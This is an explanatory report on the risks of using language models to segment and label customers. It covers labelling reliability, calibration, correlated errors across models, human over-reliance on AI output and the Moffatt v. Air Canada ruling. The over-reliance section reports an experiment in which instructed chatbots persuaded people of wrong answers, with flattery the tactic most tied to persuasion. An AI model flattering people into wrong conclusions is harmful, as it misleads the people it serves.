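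Newer models do well in a different kind of test, which compares their agreement with researchers to the researchers' agreement with one another. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave the same written instructions to 13 models, including several from 2026. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the seven studies with clearer categories, the three researchers averaged 0.61 with one another, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the researchers' agreement with one another was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

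These findings are compatible. Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which human coders disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as the truth, so their figure doesn't compare a model with a second person. Nakamura and colleagues make that comparison, but their coders had no training or trial run. A recent model therefore seems to label about as well as an educated person working alone from written instructions. That may be good enough for many campaigns, but such a person makes many mistakes.

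Rare labels can make agreement look better than it is. In one of the 14 studies, the coders agreed on 90 percent of the texts, but alpha was only 0.37, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. The same is likely to happen with a label that applies to few of a company's customers.

Vague definitions cause many of the errors. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task to say what to include, what to leave out and how to treat mixed cases, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models came close to that level, though two small ones got worse. "Likely to cancel" is vague if the company doesn't say whether a complaint about the price counts, and a better model cannot settle that question.

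Some questions also leave more room for opinion than others. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) used tweets that two trained assistants had already labelled. On a scale similar to alpha, their agreement was 0.88 on whether a tweet was relevant and 0.63 on its stance towards a law. Likewise, a segment of customers who mention a refund should be more dependable than a segment of customers who are unhappy with the company.

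### Categories that leave no room for "unclear"

Adobe publishes an article for users of Marketo, its marketing software, on using a model to sort replies to marketing emails and write the category to the customer's record. The suggested categories include "Demo Request", "Left Organization", "Deceased", "On Leave / Disability" and "Unclear / Needs Review".

Mistakes in these categories have very different costs.

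| Category | The model applies it wrongly | The model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceased** | A living customer stops hearing from the company | A bereaved family keeps getting promotions |
| **On Leave / Disability** | The company stores a false claim about someone's health | She gets sales emails while she is ill |
| **Left Organization** | The company drops a good contact | It keeps writing to an abandoned mailbox |
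| **Demo Request** | A salesperson makes one pointless call | The company loses a sale |

A single error rate for the whole classifier counts every mistake equally. A company can tolerate many calls to people who won't buy if that means it rarely misses a buyer, but it should tolerate very few living customers marked as dead. It therefore needs separate limits, for each category, on how often the classifier wrongly includes customers and how often it wrongly leaves them out.

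Some messages don't fit any category cleanly. One example in the article is a reply saying a teammate died last month. The sender is alive, but the sample prompt defines the relevant category only as an email indicating that "the person has passed away", so a model could mark the sender as dead even if it interprets the message correctly.

A category for unclear cases would help here. The article recommends one, but its sample prompt offers only "OTHER", for messages that no other category clearly fits. Ambiguous and irrelevant messages therefore get the same label, and an employee who wants to check the ambiguous ones has to read both. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. Customer.io's example of a sentiment label allows only "positive", "negative" and "neutral", so an unreadable message will probably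 be labeled neutral.

Adding an "Unknown" category can cause errors. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three small recent models true-or-false logic questions, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it about a third of the time, although every question could be answered true or false, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Meaningless extra options such as "Cerulean" attracted nearly as many answers. Adding "Unknown" made little difference on questions that already had four options.

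The models' abstentions were partly justified, because they fell on harder questions. When the researchers removed the option to abstain and asked those questions again, the models got about 66 percent right, compared with 79 percent over all the questions. A company might want an employee to review such cases, but it should expect many of them if it adds "unclear" to a yes-or-no label.

The opposite failure occurs when every option is wrong. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that read images by removing the right answer and leaving "none of the above" as the only correct choice. Performance collapsed unless the remaining options were obviously absurd. Customer messages are text, so this is only weak evidence, but a model may well give a reply about an unforeseen topic the nearest wrong label.

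The wording of the option to abstain also matters. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) distinguishes an instruction to abstain when unsure from an instruction to abstain when no listed choice is correct. A company could offer the model both options, labeled "unclear" and "none of these", and have an employee read only the cases marked "unclear".

### Labels that change with the prompt or the model

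Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change many of the labels a model assigns. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not, then repeated the test with three paraphrases of the prompt. The new labels matched the originals for 88.7, 87.0 and 84.3 percent of tasks. At those rates, a rewording would change the labels of between 11,300 and 15,700 of the subscription company's customers. The sample had equal numbers of tasks from every level of exposure, so the figure for real customers could be quite different. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also found that labels shifted between equivalent prompts, especially in labelling tasks that require interpretation.

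A marketer may reword a prompt unintentionally. Customer.io's newer set-up lets her describe a change in a sentence and have the software refine the result. According to *LLM actions*, the account-wide compliance prompt also applies to every model step, and when someone replaces a shared reference file, every step that uses it switches to the new version. A colleague who updates a price list can therefore change a classifier's input without knowing that the classifier exists. When a retired model is automatically replaced, the classifier itself changes.

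If the share of customers labelled "likely to cancel" jumps from 13 to 18 percent in October, either the customers or the labelling may have changed. To tell which, the company needs to run the old and new labelling set-ups on the same customers before it treats the rise as a sign of worse service and acts on it.

### One mistake repeated across a segment

Suppose 1,000 customers ask how to cancel the weekly reminder emails, and ten employees split the messages. If one employee misreads the question as a wish to cancel the subscription, about 100 customers get the wrong label, and a colleague may notice. If a model makes the same mistake, all 1,000 may get the wrong label and the same discount, with no inconsistency between customers to reveal the error.

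Human mistakes are less random than this comparison implies. Nakamura and colleagues found that people, crowd workers and models all disagreed most about the same ambiguous texts. But when people disagree, a company can see that there is a problem, whereas a single model usually gives similar messages the same answer. One advantage of this uniformity is that a company that finds the mistake can correct it for everyone by changing one instruction.

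Asking a second model to check the first catches fewer of these mistakes than one might expect, because models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, in a set of answers from 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it approved mistakes that it also made.

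*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, which is closer to predicting who will cancel. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect correlation. Some of this correlation may come from questions whose answers were in the training data.

The company needs to know how many of the first model's wrong labels the second one catches, and it can count them on a sample that people have labelled. This is a narrower question than whether models in general agree "too much". *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that the answer to the broader question depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, for example, people who have never met will pick it too. This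 is a fair objection to broad claims about models being alike.

A second model is more useful for finding ambiguous messages. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the human coders as on other texts. They recommend that people review those texts and use them to improve the instructions. Comparing models will not reveal mistakes that they all make.

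### What a model's stated confidence is worth

Adobe's sample prompt asks the model to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each label, although its format rules would also accept an answer without one. A company might use this number to decide which labels an employee should see, but that works only if the number helps predict whether a label is correct.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that labels marked 90 percent sure are right 90 percent of the time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that calibration alone is not enough, because a model that always states its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but gives right and wrong answers the same score. In the cancellation example, such a model would report 89.5 percent confidence for every customer, but it would be right for 29.6 percent of the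 customers it flagged and 98.8 percent of the rest. Calibration therefore has to be checked separately for each label.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says 90 percent adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive. Guessing among four options and honestly saying 25 percent gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while five models did worse than the honest guesser.

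Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, at 0.367. Nearly all its confidence values were either around 25 percent or above 80 percent. Customer.io recommends this model for quick answers such as categorization, though Customer.io's default is Claude Haiku 5.5, which the test did not include. Many of the questions were deliberately awkward, such as asking for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and a model may judge its confidence better on a customer's complaint. But the gap between models is so wide that a cutoff chosen for one may not suit its replacement.

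The errors also tend to occur where they do the most harm. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 older models stated 88 percent confidence on average but were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If newer models behave the same way with customer messages, a rule that sends low-confidence labels to an employee will send some easy cases and let some hard ones through.

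### Unequal errors and sensitive traits

An average error rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 80,000 of the subscription company's customers write in their first language and 20,000 in a second language, and 5 percent of each group will cancel. The model wrongly flags 8 percent of the staying customers in the first group and 18 percent in the second. The wrong flags number 6,080 in the first group and 3,420 in the second, for the same total of 9,500 as before. If the model is equally good at finding the customers who will cancel in both groups, every number in the original table stays the same.

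Here the second group gets more discounts it doesn't need, and the first group pays full price more often. If the same label led to slower support, the second group would wrongly get slower support more than twice as often as the first. The company would not see either effect unless it calculated the error rates for each group separately.

There is little direct evidence on errors in sorting customers into segments. The comparisons by Baumann and colleagues provide indirect evidence, because nearly half of them split texts by existing information such as the author's sex. In about a quarter of the cases where human labels showed no difference between two groups, the best models' labels showed one. A model that made the same errors at the same rates in both groups would seldom create such a difference, which suggests that uneven errors are common. The comparisons don't show which groups a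 given company's model will treat worse.

Some labels are sensitive even when they are correct. Adobe's prompt separates leave for illness, disability or injury from other leave, such as sabbaticals or parental leave. The article also suggests logging each decision with its reason and the phrases that led to it, for example in Excel, so a customer's words about her illness could end up in a marketing spreadsheet. If the company only wants to stop emailing people who are away, it needs only an "on leave" category and a return date, which would leave no health label to get wrong or leak.

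### When later steps read a label as fact

A label saved to a customer's profile loses the context that would show how doubtful it was. The profile lists the customer as "likely to cancel" but doesn't include the ambiguous message behind that label, and it includes the model's confidence only if someone chose to save it. In Customer.io, later model steps can take earlier labels as input, so a wrong label might lead the model to write an apology for problems the customer never had.

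An old label can also influence a new one. If next month's prompt includes a customer's profile with the label "likely to cancel", the model may repeat the label because of it. The company would see two consistent results, although the second depends on the first. It can prevent this by leaving old labels out of the prompt that creates new ones. If the company also stores the date, model and prompt version with each label, it can find and delete a bad batch.

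The discount also makes the record harder to interpret. When a flagged customer gets an offer and stays, the record doesn't show whether the offer kept her or she would have stayed anyway.

### Predicting who will leave and knowing whom an offer keeps

A company that knew exactly which customers would leave still would not know which ones to contact. Some of them will leave whatever it offers, and some customers who would have stayed may leave because it contacted them.

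*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes a large field experiment in which a company recommended cheaper pricing plans to some of its customers but not to others. Over the next three months, 10 percent of the customers who got the recommendation cancelled, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't. In Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*, Ascarza calls the message a wake-up call that alerted some people to how much they were spending. Others may have started to compare providers. Cancellations were highest among customers whose use was falling or varied a lot, and a company might expect a churn model to flag those same customers.

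In two experiments, Ascarza (2018, *Retention Futility*) then tested a different way of choosing customers. A membership organization in North America added a gift to its renewal letter, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East offered extra credit by text message. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"* describes the method.

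1. The company sends the offer to a random part of a pilot group and nothing to the rest.
2. It compares the two and estimates which kinds of customer the offer made more likely to stay.
3. It sends the offer to customers of those kinds in the rest of the database.

Choosing customers by their response to the offer, rather than by their risk of leaving, reduced cancellations by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk raised cancellations.

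A customer who stays because of a retention offer may still cost the company more than she brings in. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by the profit the offer is expected to add, after its cost, and calculates how many of them to contact. In two field experiments, this method produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing methods.

None of these experiments used a language model, but the result applies to forecasts made by any software. In the cancellation example, suppose the discount keeps one in ten of the 4,000 customers who were about to leave, or 400 people. Suppose it also prompts 4 percent of the 9,500 others to cancel, which matches the gap in the 2016 experiment and comes to 380 people. The company would issue €202,500 in discounts to keep a net 20 customers, about €10,000 each. A discount is more welcome than a recommendation to change plans,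 so 4 percent is probably too high. The company can find the real figure only by measuring it, not by using a more accurate classifier.

### A test to run before launch

The company can find most of these problems before the full campaign with a few hundred labelled cases and one experiment.

1. **Get reliable answers to compare with.** For labels that describe a message, two employees independently label a random sample of messages, using the instructions the model will get. Where they disagree, the company improves the instructions before it blames the model. Reading cannot settle a forecast such as "will cancel in three months". For that, the company gives the model customer records as they stood some months ago and compares its labels with who has left since.

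2. **Sample flagged and unflagged customers separately.** A purely random sample of 500 would contain about 25 future leavers, too few to say much about them. Instead, the company can draw 200 at random from the flagged customers and 300 from the others. The first group would measure a precision of 30 percent to within about 6 points. The second is less exact. Even if it contained no missed leavers at all, the true share could still be 1 percent, or 865 people. When the company combines the two groups, it has to weight them by their real sizes.

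3. **Calculate errors by label and by group.** For each category, the company counts wrong labels and missed cases, then does the same for groups such as language, age or plan, where it can lawfully use that information. Small groups need extra cases, because three errors among twenty people could easily be chance.

4. **Run the same cases again.** The company repeats the labelling once with nothing changed and once with a reworded prompt, and counts how many labels move. It keeps the sample and runs it again whenever the prompt, a reference file or the model changes.

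5. **Leave some customers untreated.** At the first launch, the company withholds the discount from a random part of the flagged customers and later compares cancellations in the two groups.

The untreated group has to be fairly large. If the company holds back 1,350 of the 13,500 flagged customers, about 30 percent of that group will cancel. A discount that persuades one in ten would-be leavers to stay, and drives nobody away, would lower the rate to about 27 percent among the rest. That 3-point drop would barely exceed the gap of about 2.6 points that chance alone could produce. Holding back half of the flagged customers reduces the chance gap to about 1.5 points. It also halves the first round of discounts, but the company loses little by that while it doesn't know whether they work. The cancellation rate in the untreated group also measures the label's precision, because the offer can't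 have affected it.

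## Why non-technical users accept wrong output

A company will run tests like these only if somebody doubts the labels. That will usually have to be the marketer who built the workflow or a manager who makes decisions based on the model's analysis. Both are prone to over-reliance, which means accepting a model's wrong output when they could have found the error. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, a term that covers automated systems of any kind.

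A marketer over-relies on a model if she accepts the label "wants to cancel" when the customer's message, one click away, asks only for fewer emails. If she accepts a forecast that a customer will cancel in June and the customer stays, the wrong forecast alone doesn't show over-reliance, since nobody could have known.

### Fluent answers and long explanations

A colleague who is guessing often shows it by hesitating or being vague. A language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so it is hard for a reader to tell them apart by the writing.

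Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people were only somewhat better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 exam and trivia questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often a person had rated the right one higher. Guessing would give 50 percent. With the models' ordinary explanations, people did so 59 to 60 percent of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, ranked the right answer higher 75 to 78 percent of the time, so the probabilities contained useful information about the models' errors that the text did not convey.

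Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest had about 9 and gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Across all the models, people rated the right answer higher than the wrong one in 54 percent of pairs with the long explanations and 57 percent with the briefest, a difference that could be due to chance. A paragraph of reasons under each label is therefore likely to make a marketer more confident in a segment without helping her find its errors.

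The models in this experiment are several generations old, and most participants knew little about the exam subjects. Newer models are right more often, so over-reliance does less harm on average, but people also have fewer reasons to check the output closely.

A workflow that runs without errors may reassure people the same way fluent writing does. In destinationCRM's *The New AI Risk for Marketers*, Stu Sjouwerman, who runs a company that sells AI-moderated interviews, argues that the dangerous mistake is now a bad decision that every connected system carries out correctly. For example, a misclassified account gets an aggressive sales sequence, and every email is delivered. He offers no data, but the discount workflow fits his description because its diagram looks the same whether or not the label was right.

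### Adopting an answer instead of working one out

Readers can also stop forming their own views. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender. Their experiments use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

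In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. Those with access to the chatbot were also 11.7 percentage points more confident in their answers, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

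The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because many people reach the tempting answer unaided. People who worked alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles, compared with 31.5 percent among those whose chatbot was wrong. This 14-point drop is the better measure of harm, but it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. If having the chatbot available didn't affect their results on those puzzles, the drop on the puzzles where they did consult it was about 27 points.

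The same experiment also gives a reason to rely on the chatbot. When it was right, people solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles. On the experiment's figures, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. The threshold is this low because people working alone got about half the puzzles wrong.

Shaw and Nave caution that laboratory puzzles may not represent everyday decisions. A marketer also knows more about her customers than anyone knows about a puzzle they are seeing for the first time. The findings may still have significant implications for anyone who manages people, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) says.

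### What a few good trials prove

Copying a model's output does much more harm when the person copying can do the task well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this with management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The experiment dates from the first year of public chatbots and was published in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026). The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what a model can do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it, so a model's success at one is poor evidence that it can do the other.

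For one task, the consultants had to write a memo recommending a course of action, using interview comments and financial data. One of the researchers explains in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that the team picked a task on which the AI would give a "wrong, but convincing, answer". Of the consultants working without AI, 84 percent got it right, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those using it. The experiment shows that experienced professionals can accept a plausible wrong answer to a problem they might have solved without AI. It doesn't show how often such tasks come up at work, and the researchers found it difficult to design one. Current models might well solve the task they chose.

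A marketer is unlikely to find the limits of what the model can do by trying her workflow a few times. If it labels five messages correctly in a row, she may conclude that it works. But she probably wrote those messages herself and made them clear, whereas a real customer may complain about a double charge and threaten to leave in the same sentence.

People may not need to see a run of successes before they trust a model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. Reliance tended to be high from the beginning. It fell when people saw evidence of errors, but it did not build up gradually as the chatbot gave right answers. Conversations persuaded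 people much more than a bare statement of the answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading them. A marketer who discusses her segment with an assistant may therefore be more convinced than one who reads a label in a table.

### Errors that nobody reports

Only some participants in these experiments learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, a chatbot with a record of right answers persuaded people 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for one with a record of wrong answers. Without it, the two were about equally persuasive, and the one that had been wrong persuaded people 48 percent of the time. The questions were hard (the average score in a trial run was 47 percent), so participants could rarely tell from their own knowledge that the chatbot was wrong.

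Marketers who build segments work in conditions closer to those without feedback. In the cancellation example, the 1,000 leavers the model missed don't know about the offer, so they can't complain about not getting it, and customers who got a discount they didn't need have no reason to complain. The marketer hears no complaints and may well take that as evidence that the labels are right.

A support agent gets more feedback than a marketer, because a customer who receives the wrong refund is likely to write back. Over-reliance on model output is therefore probably harder to correct in marketing than in support, although nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

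### Responsibility split three ways

At least three parties could check a label before it reaches a customer: the vendor that supplies the model step, the marketer who builds the workflow and the employee who launches the campaign. The marketer may assume the vendor has tested the feature, and the employee may assume the marketer has tested the prompt. Customer.io warns that models sometimes miscategorize data, which leaves the checking to its customers, but the warning doesn't specify which of their employees should do it.

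*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which people put in less effort when they shared responsibility with technology, and workers often tried less hard as an AI tool improved. These findings concern one person working with one tool, so applying them to three parties is a guess. A company can reduce the risk with little effort by naming one employee who must know each label's error rate before the campaign starts.

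### Whether expertise protects people

In the first puzzle experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more followed more of them. An increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. A company that has its most enthusiastic AI user build its workflows may be choosing the person least likely to notice errors.

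Technical knowledge helps only somewhat. *Misplaced Trust* (2020), which predates today's language models, found that machine-learning experts also followed incorrect recommendations. People strong in both mathematics and machine learning did better than most other groups, but they still followed some incorrect recommendations.

Doubting a model's output doesn't help people who don't know the subject. On the exam questions that Steyvers and colleagues used, people chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. In the cases where they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. Telling employees to be more sceptical may therefore just make them reject some correct outputs, unless they also have something to check the outputs against.

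Evidence from real support work is more favourable to AI assistance. In a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, Ni and colleagues randomly gave some human support agents an AI assistant. At the start of each chat, it drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. On average, agents with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings from customers, and the weakest agents gained the most. Ni and colleagues cite an earlier study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an assistant helped technical support staff resolve more problems per hour, with larger gains for the less skilled.

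This is consistent with the laboratory results. The experiments with planted errors measure what happens when the model is wrong, while the field studies average over its right and wrong answers. If a model's suggestion is usually better than what a new employee would write, following it without checking it can improve her work overall, even though she passes on its mistakes.

Ratings fell for the best fifth of Alibaba's agents, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues, two of whom work at Alibaba, doubt that over-reliance was the cause, because these agents used the assistant's suggestions less than other agents did and were more sceptical of them. The agents handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. The tool seems to have interrupted a routine that already worked.

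Ratings rose, but across all agents, the share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days did not change significantly. A manager who looked only at ratings would have concluded that the assistant was solving more problems.

### Which remedies work

Rewards combined with feedback have the best evidence. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right, while the other participants got neither rewards nor feedback.

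| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice rejected, after consulting the chatbot** | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| **Right advice accepted, after consulting the chatbot** | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| **Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong** | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| **Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right** | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| **Puzzles solved without a chatbot** | 42.4% | 64.2% |

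With rewards and feedback, people rejected more than twice as much wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart. But they still accepted most of the wrong advice, and when the chatbot was wrong, they were much less accurate than when they worked alone. Even with rewards and feedback, the chatbot would have to be right about 53 percent of the time to raise their average accuracy.

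The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The results from Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback alone can have a large effect. The payments are trivial, and a company's main expense is finding the right answers. It can't do this for every label, but it can have two people check a small sample each week and show the builder the errors.

Extra time alone seems to do little to stop people from following wrong advice. When Shaw and Nave set a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, participants followed 72.3 percent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 74.6 percent without a limit. The limit did make them solve fewer puzzles overall.

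The evidence on training is thin and discouraging. Some of the consultants received both access to the model and an overview of how to prompt it. According to MIT Sloan, they scored 24 percentage points below the group without AI on the memo task, while consultants with access alone scored 13 points below. The overview may have made them more confident in the tool, though the comparison can't establish that. Knowing how to prompt a model is also different from knowing when its answer is likely to be wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid for accuracy. An instruction to "flag anything you're unsure about" may therefore produce few flags. The paper lists as an open question whether teaching people how models fail would help.

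Showing a model's uncertainty helps people judge the model but doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted an explanation less when it began with words such as "I am not sure". When the researchers selected only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. They had no other source to check, whereas a marketer who sees "not sure" can open the customer's message. The wording helps only if the confidence behind it is informative, and models' stated confidence often isn't.

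Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own judgement first. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which they reduced over-reliance but often made the tool less usable and less pleasant. It doesn't report how large these effects were. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, all participants gave their own answer before they talked to the chatbot, and many still changed it. Because no group skipped this step, the experiments don't show whether answering first helped. The main drawback for a company is time, since an employee who labels every message before seeing the model's label does all the work the model was supposed to save. It makes more sense for her to do this with a sample while she is still building the workflow.

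Making output easy to verify looks more practical. The same summary reports that explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to digest, which fits the idea that people check when checking takes little effort. Suppose a marketer needs two minutes to find the message behind a label. Checking 50 labels would take an hour and 40 minutes, and she probably won't do it. If the screen shows each message next to its label and she needs ten seconds for each, checking all 50 takes about eight minutes. The software should copy the message or the payment entry directly from the company's records, because a model asked for its source can invent one.

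None of these effect sizes was measured on people building customer workflows. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments on remedies, including ones that used nutrition decisions, car purchases, medical searches and mazes. A company has to test a remedy on its own staff to know whether it works for them.

### A check with twenty outputs

A manager can test in an afternoon whether the builder spots wrong output by giving her twenty outputs from her own workflow, fifteen right and five wrong. Real errors are best, but the manager can also create errors by altering correct outputs. Two people should agree on the right answers beforehand. The builder must be able to find each error with the information she normally has.

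| Wrong output | Where the builder could find the error |
|---|---|
| The label "wants to cancel" for a customer who wants fewer emails | The customer's message |
| A reply confirming a refund that never went through | The payment log |
| An email quoting last year's price | The current price list |
| A summary reporting that complaints doubled, when they rose by a fifth | The monthly counts |
| A list of "all customers charged twice" that leaves out those who wrote in Spanish | The billing records |

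The builder decides for each output whether she would use it. The manager tells her that some may be wrong but not how many, because someone who knows there are five will keep looking until she finds them all. Even so, she will probably be more careful than on an ordinary day, so the result is likely to overstate how well she normally catches errors.

Suppose an employee reviews 20 outputs, of which 15 are right and five are wrong. She accepts 14 of the right ones and four of the wrong ones. She has made the correct decision 15 times out of 20, or 75 percent, the same score she would have got by accepting everything. Her manager should therefore record separately how many wrong outputs she rejected (one of five) and how many right ones she rejected (one of 15).

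In a test with only five errors, a low score is more informative than a high one. Someone who normally catches 80 percent of errors would catch at most one less than 1 percent of the time. But someone who normally catches half would catch four or five about 19 percent of the time, so a high score needs repeating before the manager relies on it.

Afterwards, the manager shows the builder which outputs were wrong, giving her feedback she doesn't get in her daily work. A few weeks later, the manager repeats the check with twenty new outputs, this time with the relevant message or record next to each one. If she catches four errors instead of one, the company should change the screen she works with. If she still misses the refund that never went through, the company should have software compare each confirmation with the payment log before the reply goes out.

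## When the law requires a person, and who answers for the error

A customer who reads that her refund has gone through may spend the money before she learns that it hasn't. She could blame the company, the vendor whose software sent the reply, or the developer of the model. The best-known ruling on this kind of mistake held the company responsible, although the chatbot in that case was probably not a language model.

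### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after travelling.

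Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and C$845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the reduced rate on November 17. Months of emails followed. In February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an Air Canada employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt said they did not accept.

The tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

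| What Moffatt had to show | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| It made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
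| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal summarized this argument as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", the phrase for which the case became famous. It called this a remarkable submission and held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

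The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, but the decision gives C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little.)

A link to the right answer did not protect Air Canada, and it probably would not protect a company whose agent misquotes a price and links to the price list. The decision leaves two other defences open because Air Canada hardly argued them. The airline relied on its contract terms but never submitted the relevant ones, so the tribunal did not decide whether a disclaimer would have worked. It also gave no information about how the chatbot worked. A company would have a better argument that it took reasonable care if it could show how it tested its agent,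 how often the agent was wrong and what it did about the errors.

### How much the decision settles

The Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and, as Business Law Today notes, its decision was not a court decision. Moffatt could enforce the tribunal's order like a court's, but courts do not have to follow its reasoning. In a post to a mailing list for legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

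The principle behind it is much older and stronger. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held the insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. Two weeks after the Air Canada decision, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service responsible for a false entry about a company that software had produced without any employee's involvement. Since January 1, 2026, a California statute based on a similar principle has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

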